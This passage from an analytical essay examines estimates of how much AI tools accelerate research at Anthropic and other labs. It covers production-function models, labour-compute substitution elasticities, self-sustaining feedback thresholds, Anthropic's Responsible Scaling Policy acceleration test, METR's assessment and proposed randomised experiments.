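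Kwa also acknowledges that Anthropic's research would have sped up less if the growth in code came mainly from roles outside research. Between 2021 and 2026, the company went from building its first models to running large commercial products. If product engineers merge more lines a day than researchers do, hiring more of them would raise the average even if AI had no effect.

### What identifies the estimate

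The 2.83 figure relies on two causal claims. One is that AI caused the eightfold rise in code. The evidence for this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, but it is a fairly good one because code output was flat for four years, started rising when agents arrived and accelerated as they improved. Hiring, new products and changes to the rules about what to merge could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

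The other claim is that eight times as much code produces 2.83 times as much research. The calculation uses no data on research output. Its result depends on the assumed form of the production function, the guess that coding took half of researchers' time, and the assumption that they now divide their time optimally. The range from 2.75 to 2.91 shows only how the result varies with the elasticity if everything else is correct, so it is not a margin of error.

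Anthropic could test much of this with records it probably has or could easily collect:

- **Time spent coding**, before agents and now, among researchers only. The earlier share would replace the guess of 0.5. If researchers do divide their time well, the change in the share would also reveal the elasticity: a fall would point to a value below one and a rise to a value above one.
- **Lines merged by a fixed group of people**, with the median as well as the mean, and with researchers separated from product engineers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by role and seniority.
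- **Wordiness.** A model could remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code while keeping what the code does, and Anthropic could compare how much each sample shrinks.
- **Use of the code.** Records of which code anyone ran again after a month, and which experiments relied on it, would help separate research tools from forgotten dashboards.

These records would correct the inputs to Kwa's model but wouldn't test the model itself. The randomised trial of more capable models that Cunningham and colleagues request would be more useful for that. Anthropic could give randomly chosen research teams early access to a new AI model, hold computing power fixed, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams had access. If coding took half of the teams' time and the new AI model led them to write 50% more useful code, Kwa's simple model would predict about 22% more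 research output. A much smaller gain would suggest that extra code contributes less to research than he assumes.

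## From researchers' output to the pace of AI progress: the role of compute

AI tools can speed up researchers' work without increasing their compute, the computing power available for research. Suppose agents let a team prepare 100 experiments in the time it used to need for 50, but the team still has only enough compute to run 50. It can run the 50 most promising ones, so it will learn more than before, but probably not twice as much. To turn researcher uplift into an overall speed-up, we need to know how much progress depends on labour and how much on compute.

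Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{factor for compute})^{0.45}$$

If compute stays the same, Kwa's simple estimate of 2.83 for researcher uplift at Anthropic gives a speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

The exponents in such a formula matter as much as the uplift. When a firm spends its research budget as productively as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending. Their central value of two thirds leaves one third for labour. Anthropic estimates that doubling its pace would take ten times the uplift it observes, which implies an even smaller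 exponent for labour. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain its staff reported, a fortyfold gain would double the pace, and the exponent would be ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19.

| Source of the labour exponent | Exponent | Speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill's spending shares | 0.33 | 1.41 | 8 |
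| Anthropic's "ten times", if it observed a fourfold gain | 0.19 | 1.22 | 40 |

None of these exponents comes from an experiment.

### How easily labour and compute replace each other

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute. If the true value is higher, researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. If it is lower, extra labour soon adds little. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity is about 0.83 and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

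Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that research compute *K* and staff *H* combine in the same way as code and other work in Kwa's general function, with an elasticity of σ. A firm that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

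$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where *w* is the cost of an employee and *r* is the price of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a firm with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, and a firm with an elasticity of 0 won't change its mix at all. So the slope of a line through the data is an estimate of σ.

This raw-compute model ignores the size of the models that researchers are trying to improve. As these grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a frontier-experiments model, in which research depends on how many experiments close to the size of the latest model a firm can afford. That number is proportional to *K* divided by training compute *T*, and the equation becomes

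$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln T+\text{constant}$$

The data are rough:

| Quantity | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a business database | Doesn't separate researchers from other employees |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for published models | Repeats the previous year's figure if a firm released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Applies one report about OpenAI in 2024 to every firm and year |
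| Pay | Financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites | Reliable only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of chips | Guesses which chips each firm used |

The two models give opposite answers (standard errors in brackets):

| Data used | Raw-compute model | Frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
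| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

An elasticity can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Using Greenblatt's exponents as the weights on labour and compute, we can see what each answer would mean for the pace of progress:

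| Elasticity | Speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 2.58 | 1.92 | 3.0 |

At this level of uplift, raising the elasticity from 1 to 2.58 makes little difference, but a value well below 1 makes a large one. It is therefore more important to get the frontier-experiments result right, and the evidence for it is weaker.

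Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute, which assumes that every firm could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Because *K* is always a third of *T*, the regression measures how staff numbers varied with prices and training compute, and contains no independent information about experiments. The one-third figure also seems inconsistent with the estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, although the two sources may define training differently. The result would be unaffected if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but it would be biased if the true ratio changed over time.

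The raw-compute model has better data but fails a simple check. If the model were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but using different compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate from above one to 0.89. The standard errors are also unreliable because they are calculated by treating each firm as an independent unit, and there are only four firms.

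Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The later *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers but leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

### When new opportunities change both inputs

Better records wouldn't fix another problem. Laboratories choose staff and compute together, often in response to discoveries that outsiders can't see.

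Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, and pay doubles relative to the price of compute. This alone would raise compute per employee by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. In the same period, laboratories discover that larger experiments are far more informative than they thought, so they increase compute per employee by a further factor of four. The total increase is a factor of 5.66. An analyst who attributed all of it to prices would estimate an elasticity of ln 5.66 / ln 2, or 2.5.

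The discovery may even cause part of the change in prices. If larger experiments become more valuable, so do the few people who can run them, and their pay goes up. The regression then attributes the compute purchases to higher pay, which is itself a result of the discovery.

Whitfill and Wu try to solve this by using the general level of skilled wages near each firm as an instrument. They argue that this wage level, which affects what the firm pays, has no direct effect on how AI research works. The estimates barely change, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments. But an AI boom can raise skilled wages around San Francisco while also changing how much compute laboratories want, which would make the instrument invalid. In the frontier-experiments model, the instrument is also only a borderline predictor of relative prices (its F-statistic is 9.9, and a common rule of thumb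 is at least 10).

An instrument for compute would have to change a laboratory's supply of compute, or the price it pays, for reasons unrelated to the value of research. For example, two laboratories might expect equally large data centres in January, but a fault in the electricity grid delays one of them until July. An analyst could compare their progress over those six months, provided the delayed laboratory did not foresee the fault and hire more people to compensate. The delay also must not affect progress in other ways, such as by postponing a large training run or leaving the company with too little revenue to pay its staff. A single delay would be too little evidence, so the analyst would need many of them, along with private data on research output.

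### Is AI progress feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from a condition with three parts:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{extra research effort per index point} \times \text{index points per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

"Efficiency" here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability.

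- **Return to research** is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers assume that both triple every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- **Index points per unit of efficiency** come from the relationship between training compute and scores on the index. Multiplying compute by *e*, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points. The researchers assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
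- **Extra research effort per index point** is the unknown, so they solve for it. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

With a return of 15%, one extra point raises research effort by 15%. That eventually raises efficiency by about 15%, which adds 6.5 × 0.15 points, or roughly one more point. That point can then start another round of about the same size.

The researchers compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear gain from AI. If output rose fourfold over those 16 points, the average gain per point was

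$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

At that rate, each new point leads to only about 0.56 of a further point (6.5 × ln 4 / 16), so the effect dies out. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold gain over the 16 points.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and, as Cunningham and colleagues say, very likely too high. Even if it were correct, it would apply only to labour, which is one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponents, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1, which is about 5% for each of the 16 points. The two figures also refer to different models, since staff gave the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8.

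However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. If the first eight points raised output by a factor of 1.3 and the last eight by 3.1, the total would still be about four, but the gain per point would have risen from 3% to 15%, right at the threshold. The researchers think the return is increasing, and point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview beat humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

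The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make the return to research 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has been growing twice as fast as they assume, because laboratories now run so many agents, the threshold would be about 30%. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which combine growth in staff and compute, give a return of 0.96, close to the value of 1 in the calibration. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but its inputs are too uncertain to establish which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

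### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic has its own threshold for acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version of the policy, two things have to be true:

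1. Anthropic observes or expects its capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI plausibly accounts for this, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic has reported getting steadily closer to the threshold. Kwa reports that Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview called the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold. Its September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

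METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared days later, based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment, thinks these findings mean that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

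That conclusion depends on how we read the second condition. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.6. That meets the condition if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself. The baseline matters too. AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, so the increase could be larger if measured from an earlier period.

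It is difficult to attribute faster progress to AI tools because no one can observe how the same laboratory would have done without them. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year. With Greenblatt's exponents, tripling compute and multiplying staff by 2.5 would raise research effort by a factor of 3^0.45 × 2.5^0.55, or about 2.7, in a year, even without AI tools. The pace of progress hasn't risen by that much every year, presumably because improvements get harder to find.

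Now suppose the pace doubles in such a year. How much of this AI caused depends on how much harder progress became, which nobody observes:

| Factor by which progress became harder | Increase in pace due to AI | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 times | 2.0 |
| 2.7 | 2.0 times | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.6 times | 5.6 |

All three rows are consistent with the same doubling. Past data can suggest a typical value for the first column, but a new training method could make one year unusually easy. Other laboratories aren't a clean control group either, because they also use AI and learn from each other's discoveries.

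It also takes time to tell a lasting change in pace from a single jump, because only later models can show whether the faster pace continues. If a laboratory normally gains 5 points every six months, one model that adds an extra 5 points makes the pace for that half-year appear to double. Mowshowitz argues that one jump at Mythos Preview could explain the results from public models alone, but not those from Anthropic's unreleased models. Including more of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

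Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defends the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, and promises a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

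### What OpenAI's compute figures show

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens (pieces of text) that its agents processed grew about 22-fold. OpenAI adds that these figures alone don't measure research progress.

Figures on compute spent on agents are good evidence of use, but they measure an input to research rather than its output. A 100-fold increase could take agents' share of compute from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and OpenAI didn't publish the level. Chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time. If agents take 10% of research compute away from experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers have to become about 9% more productive to keep the pace of progress unchanged.

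The share would be much more useful than its growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues propose a second way to estimate the extra research effort per index point:

$$\text{extra effort per point} = \gamma_C \times \text{share of research spending that goes on running AI}$$

Here γ_C measures the extent to which better models can replace more copies, and older studies estimate it at 0.15 to 0.3 per point. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. Even the 9% estimate would require roughly 30% to 60%. The researchers think the actual share is probably still low, so this method suggests a weaker feedback loop than the staff survey does. However, the method assumes that laboratories spend their money optimally, and the estimates of γ_C predate current agents.

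### Experiments that laboratories could run

A laboratory could learn more by varying the inputs itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, and Ho and Whitfill propose allocating compute budgets at random. Because chance would decide which teams get more, hidden opportunities could no longer affect both inputs at once.

The changes would have to be large. With Greenblatt's exponents as weights, extra labour and fixed compute would raise a team's output as follows:

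| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Eight times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 1.46 times | 3.1 times |
| 2.58 | 1.52 times | 4.2 times |

Doubling labour gives similar results whatever the elasticity. If the logarithm of output varies between similar teams with a spread of 0.5, a laboratory that doubled labour would need about 860 teams to reliably distinguish the top row from the bottom one. If it multiplied labour by eight instead, 13 teams might be enough. The laboratory would also have to test several amounts of labour, because a weak response to extra labour could mean either a low elasticity or a low weight on labour.

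A company is unlikely to make some of its research teams eight times larger for a trial, and the new researchers would need months of training. A promising alternative is to use AI labour in place of human labour. A laboratory could give some teams eight times as many agents while holding each team's compute for experiments fixed. It would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately, or the teams with more labour would also have more compute. The result might not apply to human researchers, who may have better judgement about what to try. But for forecasting what happens as AI takes over research, it is more relevant to know how well AI labour can substitute for compute.

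Either experiment might miss bottlenecks that appear only at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they usually carry over, researchers can learn from small experiments and compute matters less. But confirming this for the latest models takes a full-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

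**A trial comparing a newer model with an older one** would measure the missing number in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration more directly. The models should be several points apart. With a one-point gap, like that between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, a laboratory would have to detect a 15% difference in research effort. That is about the margin of error that a trial with 500 researchers could achieve, even if it measured an output as frequent as pull requests. With a three-point gap, the difference to detect would be 52% (1.15³). Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to become about 2.1 times as productive to raise research effort that much with compute fixed.

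The laboratory could also randomise compute in the same trial, so that some teams get the newer model, some get extra compute, some get both and some get neither. If the newer model helps teams with extra compute much more than it helps the others, compute is limiting what researchers can do with better AI. This trial would need more teams than one that randomises only the model.

Cunningham and colleagues' easiest proposal to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a manager answers 30%, 40% and 80%. These answers are consistent, since 1.3 × 1.4 is about 1.8, and they imply a labour exponent of ln 1.3 / ln 2, or 0.38. An uplift of 2.83 would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.48. But asking about doubling provides little information about the elasticity, for the same reason that doubling teams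 does. Managers may also exaggerate the value of whichever input they hope to get more of. A laboratory could check their reliability by recording their predictions before it next moves staff or compute between teams, then comparing them with the results.
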